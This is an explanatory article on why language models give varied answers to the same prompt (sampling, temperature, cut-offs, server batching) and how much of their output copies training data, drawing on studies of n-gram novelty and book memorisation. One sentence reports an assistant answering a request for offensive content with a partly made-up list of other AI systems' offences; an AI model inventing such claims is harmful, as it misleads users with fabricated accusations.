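# Output variance and novelty in generative language models

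## What do "unpredictable" and "derivative" mean for a language model?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or the opening of a story, it returns words that plausibly follow. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT around these models.

Critics often call language models unpredictable, because the same prompt can produce different answers, and derivative, because the models learn from text that people have already written. The first complaint concerns *output variance*, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other. The second concerns *novelty*, which is how far an output lies from a stated reference outside that set of answers, such as the text the model learned from.

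### How a language model produces text

The model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. In the talk *ChatGP-why*, Bender (2023), a linguist and one of the best-known critics of these systems, defines a neural language model as a network that takes in a sequence of words and outputs the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next.

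Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat on the". The model might assign 0.5 to "mat", 0.3 to "sofa" and the remaining 0.2 to everything else. Software around the model draws one token at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more such draws. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each one computed from the prompt and all the tokens before it:

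P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Operators can change how the software chooses each token. They can have it always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or they can flatten or sharpen the probabilities with a setting called temperature. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples drawn from it. A single answer is one sample, and it reveals little about the other answers the model could have given.

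The probabilities come from training. Developers gather a very large body of text, the training data, and have the network predict each next token in it. The standard penalty for a prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is one bit for a probability of 0.5, two bits for 0.25, and zero for 1. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the penalty. This stage produces a *base model*, which only continues text. Given a question, a base model may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common in its data.

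*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, and then on signals of which responses people prefer. Lin stresses that this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter. An assistant's probabilities therefore no longer straightforwardly reflect how people write. The weights don't change while people use the model, so learning can't explain why the same model answers the same input differently on different days.

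### Chance and opacity

"Unpredictable" covers two situations that call for different remedies. In one, individual outcomes are random but their frequencies are stable. Nobody can predict the next roll of a fair die, but over 6,000 rolls each face will turn up about 1,000 times. Sampling a token works the same way. If "sofa" has a probability of 0.3, nobody can predict whether a single draw will produce it, but 1,000 draws will contain about 300 sofas. In roughly 95 of every 100 such batches, the count will fall between 272 and 328.

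Alan Turing (1950) gave a small example of this in his essay on whether machines can think. He wanted a digital computer to imitate an analogue machine whose exact answers it could not predict. He suggested that the computer could answer a request for the value of pi at random, giving 3.14 with probability 0.55, 3.15 with 0.19, 3.13 with 0.15, and dividing the remaining 0.11 between 3.12 and 3.16. Anyone who knows these probabilities knows everything about the replies except which one will come next.

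A program can be unpredictable without any randomness if it is opaque, meaning that an observer cannot work out its rule. Turing also described a program that he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. When an operator typed in a sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for a number not yet tried. His argument concerns machines that follow fixed rules, so the output variance for any given number is zero.

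A language model can be unpredictable because of both chance and opacity. Repeated sampling helps with the chance, because running one prompt a thousand times shows how often its common answers occur. It helps much less with the opacity, because those runs may not help anyone predict the answers to an untried prompt. Greedy decoding removes the random draw but not the opacity, so the model resembles a vastly larger version of Turing's Manchester program.

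### New compared with what?

Whether an output is novel depends on what it is compared with, and people who argue about whether a model is original often have different comparisons in mind. The narrowest comparison is with the training data. Whether an output occurs there is a factual question that anyone with access to the data can investigate. This is the question at issue when people say that a model has memorised a text.

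A claim of discovery is judged against everything published, which is a wider reference than the model's training data. If a model produces a proof that is missing from its training data but was already published in a journal the developers never collected, the proof is new relative to that data but is not a mathematical discovery.

The last reference point is what a reader expects. Expectations vary, so a standard trick from one field can astonish someone from another. Lin recalls the 37th move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. It was considered a move that a professional would almost never play, but it proved highly effective. As professionals took it up, it stopped being surprising, although the date it entered the record of human play did not change.

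Whether a text is derivative also depends on whether the comparison concerns wording or ideas, since an essay made up entirely of new sentences can still contain no new ideas. Lin examines the AI policies of academic publishers, some of whom warn that a model may reproduce chunks of existing text. Lin argues that unacknowledged paraphrase and the copying of an argument's structure are more common failures.

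None of these reference points measures quality, and novel wording is trivially easy to produce. If ten tokens are drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences, while a training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most about 10¹³ sequences of that length. The draw will almost certainly be new to the training data, and almost certainly gibberish. Turing made a similar point about machines in general. He thought that most programs a computer could run would do something that looks senseless or random, and that intelligent behaviour presumably departs only slightly from strict computation.

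There has to be a way to tell good novelties from bad ones. For AlphaGo, the rules of the game provided it, since they determine who wins. In another of Lin's cases, it was an artist's judgment. Bennett Miller made more than 100,000 pictures with the image generator DALL·E for an exhibition and showed about 20 of them.

Output variance and novelty can therefore occur in any combination. The examples below take everything published as the reference.

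| | Derivative | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| **Low output variance** | Reciting a famous speech, the same each time | Reliably giving the same new proof |
| **High output variance** | Reshuffling stock phrases into a different text on each run | Writing varied and original stories |

The four cells combine the ends of two scales, and most real output lies between them. Anyone who tests originality by rerunning a prompt can easily misjudge two of the cells. The reshuffled phrases seem inventive because they change with every run, while the new proof seems canned because it comes out the same each time.

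### Where the complaints come from

The charge that machines are derivative is older than electronic computing. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical general-purpose computer. Turing quotes her as saying that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her machine is unoriginal because it only carries out what its operators have settled in advance. Today's critics still call machines unoriginal, but they no longer say that machines only do what they are told.

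Turing drew two objections from Lovelace's remark. The first is that a machine can "never do anything really new". He replied with the proverb that there is nothing new under the sun, and asked who can be certain that his own original work did not grow out of what his teachers taught him or out of well-known general principles. The second, which he considered the better variant, is that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated in a hurry and got his expectations wrong. He thought this objection rested on the fallacy that a mind which grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences.

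Turing expected critics to reply that such surprises come from a creative act in his own mind and do the machine no credit. He answered that finding anything surprising takes such an act, whether the source is a person, a book or a machine. That is a fair answer about surprise, but surprise doesn't show that the machine originated anything. Someone who misjudges a voltage and is startled by the result has learned something about his own arithmetic. Turing's reply on surprise is therefore much stronger than his reply on novelty, where he does little more than ask whether people would pass the same test.

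Turing's remarks on learning machines are a stronger objection to Lovelace's view. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, so he found it strange to claim that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. His description fits the developers of language models fairly well, since they choose the data and the training procedure but do not write the rules that result from training.

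The best-known modern version of the complaint is in Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* calls a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training text, guided by how likely they are to occur together and not by what they mean. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats what it has heard, so the phrase calls the model both unpredictable and derivative. The system it describes belongs with the reshuffled stock phrases in the table.

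Bender, Gebru and colleagues were making a narrower argument than the slogan suggests, one about meaning. They argued that people who talk to each other model each other's beliefs and intentions, and that readers do this out of habit even when a text has no speaker, so readers themselves supply the coherence they find in a model's output. This argument doesn't require the output to be copied, and stitching old sequences together will usually produce new ones. The paper treats the retrieval of memorised information as a separate risk. Lin argues that the phrase began as shorthand for a broad critique of scale, data and harm, and became a folk theory once people used it as a complete account of what models can do.

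In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong form of that folk theory, which holds that superficial statistics, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything a model does. They described the rules of invented languages in plain English, without examples, and chose rules whose correct answers would be unlikely strings in ordinary text. Five model set-ups each produced 50 outputs for every rule. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and some outputs exactly matched the answer key to a complex translation. Familiar patterns still strongly influenced the outputs. The preprint reports initial results for part of a larger set of rules. The researchers claim only to have shown that some abstraction from meaning exists, and they do not suggest that the models have human-like understanding.

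This is decent evidence against the strong parrot theory. It is weaker evidence of originality, because although the strings were unlike ordinary text, the models were applying languages that the researchers had invented and supplied in the prompt. The result is consistent with Lovelace's view, since the machines did what people knew how to order them to do.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that the parrot metaphor does not fit reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It also argues that people who think of these models as parrots may underestimate them and become more vulnerable to their risks.

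The standard reference on unpredictability is *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. As developers increase computing power, data and model size in the right proportions, a model's average prediction penalty on a broad body of text falls along a smooth curve, but particular abilities do not follow that curve. Versions of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion weights and 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a season's average.

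Most of the surprise in that paper comes from opacity. Developers could not foresee what a larger model would be able to do, or how an existing one would respond to an untested input. Only one of the features the paper lists concerns the spread of outputs for a fixed input, and the paper treats it briefly as the more familiar kind of surprise. In its example, an assistant was asked for something offensive and answered with a partly made-up list of offences by other AI systems. Even this is a single unexpected answer, and measuring output variance would take many answers to the same request.

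### Do the complaints contradict each other?

An obvious objection to calling a language model both unpredictable and derivative is that the two complaints contradict each other. If a model only repeats its training data, someone who knows that data should be able to predict the output, so output that nobody can predict must contain something that was not in the data.

Output can be unpredictable and still derivative, because old material can combine in more ways than anyone can anticipate. Suppose a program writes a letter of condolence by drawing at random one of ten stock openings, one of ten stock middles and one of ten stock endings. There are 1,000 possible letters, and two draws have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching. A reader who knows all thirty phrases still cannot predict the next letter, although every phrase in it was already in use. The opposite is also possible. A program that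 computes a digit of pi no one has computed before will print the same digit on every run, even though that digit is new.

A reader who calls an answer derivative because he expected it cannot also call it unpredictable in the same respect. Usually, though, the two complaints are about different aspects of the output. For example, a user might complain that a chatbot's love poems are all alike and also that it never writes the same one twice. Both complaints can be true if the first is about the poems' ideas and the second is about their wording.

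Variance and novelty are not wholly independent either. A training set is finite, so a model that spreads its answers evenly over more strings than the set contains must produce some that are not in the set. Enough variance therefore guarantees some new wording, but not new ideas, as the thousand letters of condolence show.

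## Why does the same prompt give different answers?

Most of the variation in a language model's answers comes from the random draw that selects each token, and one different token near the start can change everything after it. Shared servers also cause variation, even when an operator turns the random draw off.

When a user asks the same question twice in one chat, the model receives a different input the second time, because that input also contains the first question and its answer. Chat applications may also add text that the user never sees, such as the company's instructions or the date. The explanation below applies to runs in which the whole input is identical.

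### From scores to a token

At each step the network computes a number, the *score* or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A score can be positive or negative, and a higher one marks a likelier continuation. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T enters at this point:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T) + …)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and e is about 2.718. Raising e to any power gives a positive number, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

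If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, then at temperature 1 the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These total 11.11, so the first token has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the exponential step, and a temperature of 2 halves it.

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 | Entropy |
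|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 bits |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 bits |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.47 bits |

The software then picks a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 selects the first token, a number between 0.67 and 0.91 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third. The software adds the selected token to the text and repeats the process until it selects an end token or the text reaches a length limit.

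Entropy, in the last column, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible tokens. It is the average of −log₂ p, weighted by each token's probability, and it is zero when one token is certain. With three tokens, entropy is highest when all three are equally likely, at 1.58 bits, so a temperature of 2 already brings this example close to an even spread.

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e^((sᵢ − sⱼ)/T), so only the gap between their scores matters at a given temperature. A lead of one point makes a token 7.4 times as likely as its rival at temperature 0.5, 2.7 times at temperature 1 and 1.6 times at temperature 2. A lead of ten points gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 at temperature 1 and still about 148 to 1 at temperature 2. The same temperature can therefore greatly change the opening of a story but barely affect the answer to "What is the capital of France?" Post-training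 often widens these leads, which helps explain why an assistant's answers can look alike at ordinary temperatures.

The formula would divide by zero at temperature 0. As T shrinks towards zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1, so software treats a setting of 0 as greedy decoding.

### Which tokens and texts remain possible

Temperature divides every token's score by the same positive number, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The most probable token at any given step is therefore the same at temperature 0.5 as at temperature 2. A positive temperature also doesn't exclude any token, unless its probability is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

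Operators can use a cut-off to exclude unlikely tokens. *Top-k* keeps the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Min-p* removes every token whose probability is less than a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

In the example at temperature 1, a top-k of 2 removes the third token and leaves probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. A top-p of 0.9 has the same effect, since the first two tokens add up to 0.91. A min-p of 0.1 removes tokens with probabilities below 0.067, so it keeps the third token, which has a probability of 0.09. A min-p of 0.2 would remove it. Top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, whereas the other two methods keep more when the probabilities are spread out. Their results therefore depend on temperature.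 If the software first raises the temperature to 2, the first two tokens add up to only 0.81, and a top-p of 0.9 keeps the third as well.

Commercial services may apply a cut-off that users can't remove. The documentation for Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists a top-p of 0.95 that users of one model cannot change. A fixed cut-off like this makes some continuations impossible at a given step, however often a user tries.

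Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens by probability at each step, but it can change the ranking of whole texts. Suppose a model answers the request "Name a place" with two tokens. At temperature 1, it starts with "New" with probability 0.6 and "Los" with probability 0.4. If it starts with "New", it continues with "York" (0.5), "Orleans" (0.25) or "Delhi" (0.25). If it starts with "Los", it continues with "Angeles" (0.8) or "Alamos" (0.2). "Los Angeles" is therefore the most likely answer, with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, compared with 0.30 for "New York". At temperature 0.5, "New York" is the most likely, with probability 0.46, compared with 0.29 for "Los Angeles".

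Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each of these probabilities and rescales them at each step separately. "New York" rises to 0.46 and "Los Angeles" falls to 0.29. The order changes because rescaling divides by the sum of the squared probabilities, which depends on the text so far. That sum is 0.375 after "New" and 0.68 after "Los", so rescaling raises "York" much more than "Angeles". Squaring the probabilities of complete answers and rescaling once would have kept "Los Angeles" more probable. Greedy decoding gives "New York" every time, so it does not always return the most probable text.

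### How often a rare answer appears

Suppose an answer has probability p on each run. It could be one exact text or any text of a certain kind, such as one with a particular mistake. A single run misses it with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is:

P(at least once in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An answer with a probability of 0.001 on each run has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 runs. People often expect the chance to be close to 100%, because the answer appears once per 1,000 runs on average. But about 37% of 1,000-run batches don't contain the answer at all, another 37% contain it exactly once, and 26% contain it two or more times. It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer.

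Temperature can change these odds greatly. The third token in the earlier example has a 15% chance of appearing at least once in ten draws at temperature 0.5, 61% at temperature 1 and 87% at temperature 2.

A possible text can also be very unlikely to appear. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.5, that exact answer has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a billion billion runs would almost certainly not produce it. For long answers, the frequency of a kind of answer is usually more useful to measure than the frequency of one exact wording.

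### Why temperature 0 still varies

On shared servers, identical prompts often produce different answers even under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives the clearest account of the cause.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

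The order of the additions must therefore vary between runs, and a common explanation is parallel processing. Graphics chips divide work among many cores, and if the chip adds up partial results as the cores finish, the order is unpredictable. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (Karelin, Nakajima et al., 2025) gives an explanation of this type, in which the network then amplifies the tiny differences. Thinking Machines considers it incomplete. It reports that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip with the same data gives exactly the same result every time, and that a language model typically uses no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

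Thinking Machines instead attributes the differences to batch size. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. When the batch is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly alter the scores for one user's prompt, although no content from their prompts enters it.

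A tiny change in the scores usually doesn't change the output. But if two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues a different text. The server would repeat its output exactly if it received the same set of requests, but users can't see or control the other requests, so the output looks random to them.

Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs chosen at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 answers gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Most of the variation must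 have arisen later, since 992 answers still agreed at that point.

Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true where the answers first diverge. At least at that point, counting distinct texts makes the model seem more erratic than a reader would find it. Thinking Machines tested one prompt on one model, and the number of distinct answers would presumably depend on the length of the text and on how often the most likely next tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

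Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the relevant operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model on one chip, standard software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The first version of the deterministic software took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42. The company had put little effort into optimisation, so a later version might well narrow the gap.

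Karelin and colleagues more boldly suggest that unrepeatable behaviour might be a basis for genuine novelty in machines. In this experiment, however, the unrepeatability came from an engineering choice about speed, and the remedy removed it without changing what the model had learned.

### How much of the variation comes from sampling

Changing the wording of a prompt or switching to another model also changes the answer, and one answer from each of two prompts isn't enough to separate the effect of the prompt from chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by giving 10 versions of a creativity prompt to 12 models and collecting 100 answers for each pairing, 12,000 in all. Every prompt asked for uses for a plastic bottle, a standard type of creativity test. The models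 ran at their providers' default settings.

An automated system rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings within each answer. They also counted the ideas in each answer, a measure psychologists call fluency. They then used a statistical model to divide the variance of each measure into four parts: differences between language models, differences between prompts, unusual responses by particular models to particular prompts, and differences between answers when the same model received the same prompt again.

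| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs of the same pairing | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 10.8% is what remains after subtracting the three shares that Haase and colleagues report for the number of ideas. Prompts had little effect on how many ideas the models gave, but none of the prompts asked for many or few.

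These percentages depend on which prompts and models the researchers chose. Three very different prompts raised originality. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, another told it to avoid generic ideas, and a third told it to think across fields such as art and survival. Four others only reworded, reformatted or reordered the basic request or added typing errors, and they scored about the same as the original. Merely rephrasing a question therefore probably matters much less than the 36.4% figure suggests.

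The 10.6% for repeated runs probably understates how much individual ideas vary. Two OpenAI models listed more than 150 ideas per answer on average, so good and bad ideas largely cancel out in an answer's average rating. If the ideas varied independently, the average of 150 ratings would fluctuate about 12 times less than a single rating. Two answers can also earn the same score without sharing any ideas. However, Haase and colleagues acknowledge that the figure may include server effects as well as the random draw.

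The average can also hide occasional excellent answers. xAI's model Grok 4.1 ranked third for average originality but produced 66 of the answers in the top 1%. Haase and colleagues recommend at least 50 runs to capture the full spread and the chance of such answers. That is much better than one run, but the at-least-once formula suggests it is still rather few, because 50 runs have only about a 40% chance of including an answer that occurs once in a hundred. A 95% chance takes about 300 runs.

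### Who can still set the temperature

Programmers used to set temperature routinely when sending requests to a company's model, but several leading developers have now withdrawn the setting from their newer models. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted a temperature or a top-p value, but not both in the same request, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025). Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a stricter rule: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can also reject these settings. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 have the same restriction, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. The older Sonnet 4.6 evidently still accepts non-default values, since a note from November 2026 explains how they affect the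 hidden watermark in its text.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its reference page for programmers, *Create chat completion*, warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message stating that the model supports only the default temperature of 1. Another user's table, posted in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as an exception that accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning is off.

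That exception seems to be gone for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many companies' models, reports that Astra doesn't accept a temperature setting when reasoning is on. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning levels from low to max and no way to turn reasoning off. Moonshot AI also fixes the temperature of the Kimi model with a fixed top-p.

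Many of these models offer a control for reasoning effort instead. On Opus 5.5, for example, it sets how much the model thinks before it answers, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Temperature affects how strongly the probabilities favour the most likely token at each step, so the effort control does not replace it. Extra reasoning might lead more runs to the same answer, but the reasoning is itself sampled, so it can also differ from run to run.

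Fixing the temperature at 1 leaves the random draw in place, so users of these services can no longer request greedy decoding. They can still run a prompt many times and compare the answers. Researchers who want to vary the temperature can run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. They can then see the model's scores and choose any temperature or cut-off, as Thinking Machines did with Qwen.

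## How much of the output is copied from the training data?

Language models constantly reuse short phrases, as people do, and occasionally reproduce long passages word for word. In the most thorough count of ordinary samples, a model with 12 billion weights repeated ten-token sequences from its training data about three and a half times as often as human writers did. Some models have memorised almost all of a few famous books, but little of most others.

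### Counting new sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The *n-gram novelty* of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the training data. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) illustrates the measure by checking the text "lloyd" against a toy corpus, "hello$world$", in which each character is a token and the dollar sign marks the end of a document.

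| n | Sequences in "lloyd" | New sequences | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l, l, o, y, d | y | 1/5 |
| 2 | ll, lo, oy, yd | oy, yd | 2/4 |
| 3 | llo, loy, oyd | loy, oyd | 2/3 |
| 4 | lloy, loyd | lloy, loyd | 2/2 |

Novelty, the share of n-token sequences in the output that don't appear in the training data, never falls as n grows, because every part of a copied sequence also appears in that data. Almost any text scores near zero for single tokens and near 100% for sequences of a hundred, so a novelty figure means little unless n is given.

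The *longest matching suffix* does not require choosing n. It measures, for each token in a text, the length of the longest sequence ending at that token that also occurs in the corpus. For "lloyd" the lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, with a mean of 1.4 and a maximum of 3. The third length is 3 because "llo" occurs in "hello", and the fourth is 0 because the corpus contains no "y". These lengths give the novelty for any n, since an n-gram is new exactly when the length at its last token is less than n. The three-letter sequences in "lloyd" end where the lengths are 3, 0 and 1, so two of the three are new.

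Comparing each sequence with hundreds of billions of tokens one by one would take far too long. Merrill and colleagues built an index called Rusty-DAWG, using a data structure that researchers had applied to genomes. The program reads a text once, and each new token either extends the current match or sends the program back to a shorter one. The time this takes does not grow with the size of the corpus.

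### Two counts, three years apart

An earlier study, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021), used models with much smaller training sets. It introduced a set of tests called RAVEN and applied them to three networks of different designs, all trained on the same 103 million words of Wikipedia, and to OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model continued each of 1,000 prompts for about 1,000 words, with a top-k of 40. The prompts came from text held out of training, and the human continuations of the same prompts served as the baseline.

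In the Wikipedia models' output, 2% to 3% of word pairs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word sequences, the share was 17% to 22% in the models' output and 31% in the human text. Most five-word sequences were new for every model, and beyond six words the models' output had a larger share of new sequences than the human text. McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the models were just slotting words into memorised sentence patterns. In one model's output, 74% of sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had.

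GPT-2 sometimes reproduced training passages more than 1,000 words long. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repetition in the training data was the cause. The Wikipedia training data contains 159 formulaic articles about the Boat Race, a rowing competition. All three models trained on Wikipedia produced the same 100-word sequence, which occurs 56 times in that data.

Merrill and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale with Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Pythia's training data, the Pile, is a public collection of 334 billion tokens of web text, books, code and email. Each model generated 500 documents of 1,000 tokens, with no prompt and without excluding unlikely tokens from sampling.

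The Pile's validation text, the obvious human baseline, overlaps with the training data even though it had been set aside from it. Merrill and colleagues sampled 500 validation documents and found that 2.4% occurred whole in the training data and a quarter shared a run of at least 50 tokens with it.

Overlap on that scale is very unlikely to be chance. Merrill and colleagues assumed that nine tokens in ten have at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty. On that assumption, each extra token cuts the chance of an accidental match to about a third of what it was, on average, and at 30 tokens the chance is below 0.1%, even with 334 billion tokens to match against. More likely, the collection held several copies of some documents, and these ended up on both sides of the split. Even a model that copied heavily could look original compared with such a baseline.

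Merrill and colleagues therefore turned to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete.

| Sequence length | New in Pythia-12B's text | New in later human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model's text was slightly more novel than the human text for sequences of up to four tokens, but less novel for longer ones. Many of the long matches were licences and standard lines of code. One was a 64-token piece of a software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

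These results are the reverse of RAVEN's for both short and long sequences. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the size of the models and their training data may explain the difference, but two differences in method could also matter. A top-k of 40 removes unlikely tokens, which are the most likely to form new word pairs. RAVEN's human baseline came from the same collections as the training data, so it may have contained duplicates too. The later study is safer to rely on for long sequences.

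### Model size and sampling settings

Larger Pythia models copied more. The mean longest matching suffix was 4.2 tokens for the smallest model and 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for the later human text. By this measure, the three smallest models copied slightly less than people did. McCoy and colleagues had found no clear effect of size, but they compared only GPT-2's four sizes on one training set.

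Sampling settings had a stronger effect. When Merrill and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.5, the share of Pythia-12B's ten-token sequences that were novel fell from 93% to 71%. A top-p cut-off of 0.85 also reduced novelty, raising the mean longest matching suffix from 6.2 to 15.0. A temperature of 1.1 instead lowered the mean from 6.2 to 4.3, below the human figure.

Lowering the temperature seems to increase copying because the model already gives higher probability to text from its training data. Merrill and colleagues tested how well Pythia-12B predicted the last token of sequences in the validation text. For sequences longer than ten tokens, its prediction loss was about half as large if the whole sequence occurred in the training data. Familiar sequences may also be easier to predict for other reasons, though the researchers doubt that this explains much of the gap. At temperature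 1, the tokens that depart from a memorised passage still have enough combined probability that the model picks one fairly often. A lower temperature reduces that probability, so the model follows the passage for longer.

*Beam search* keeps several partial texts at once, extends each one, and retains those with the highest total probability. Using beam search with eight partial texts, Pythia-12B reproduced a 408-token passage from its training data.

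That figure is the most striking in the study but also one of the least informative, because with no prompt and no random draw, the method produces the same document every time. With four partial texts, the longest copied sequence was only 18 tokens. When Merrill and colleagues started beam search from a variety of training passages, eight partial texts still reduced novelty, but less drastically. The figure of 69% new ten-token sequences for greedy decoding from an empty prompt also comes from a single document.

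A few extreme documents can also move the mean length of the matching suffix while the typical document stays the same. In a 1,000-token document copied whole, the matching suffix grows from 1 to 1,000 tokens, which adds about 1 to the mean across 500 documents. Something similar happened when Merrill and colleagues gave Pythia-12B the first 100 tokens of training documents. The mean rose from 6.2 to 7.6, but the median did not change.

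### Memorisation as a probability

A count of copied sequences covers only the samples drawn, so it can miss memorised passages. A model may have memorised a passage and still produce it rarely, because the probabilities of the passage's tokens multiply. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. The whole passage then has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

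A model has a realistic chance of producing a given 50-token passage only if it is close to certain of nearly every token. In ordinary prose, such certainty is a strong sign of memorisation.

The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether greedy decoding returns the other 50 exactly. Cooper and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the model would return those 50 tokens when sampling at temperature 1 with a top-k of 40. Because they already knew the passage, they could run the network over it once and multiply the probabilities of the last 50 tokens, without drawing any samples.

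A 30-billion-weight version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, had a 35% probability of reproducing one quotation from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, so someone who repeated the prompt would need fewer than three attempts on average to get it. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one in 1,000 attempts. By the at-least-once formula, someone who tries a passage at that threshold ten times has only about a 1% chance of seeing it, so a few answers that don't contain a text are poor evidence that the model has not memorised it.

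### Whole books

Cooper and colleagues applied this method to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. They started a new test every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books.

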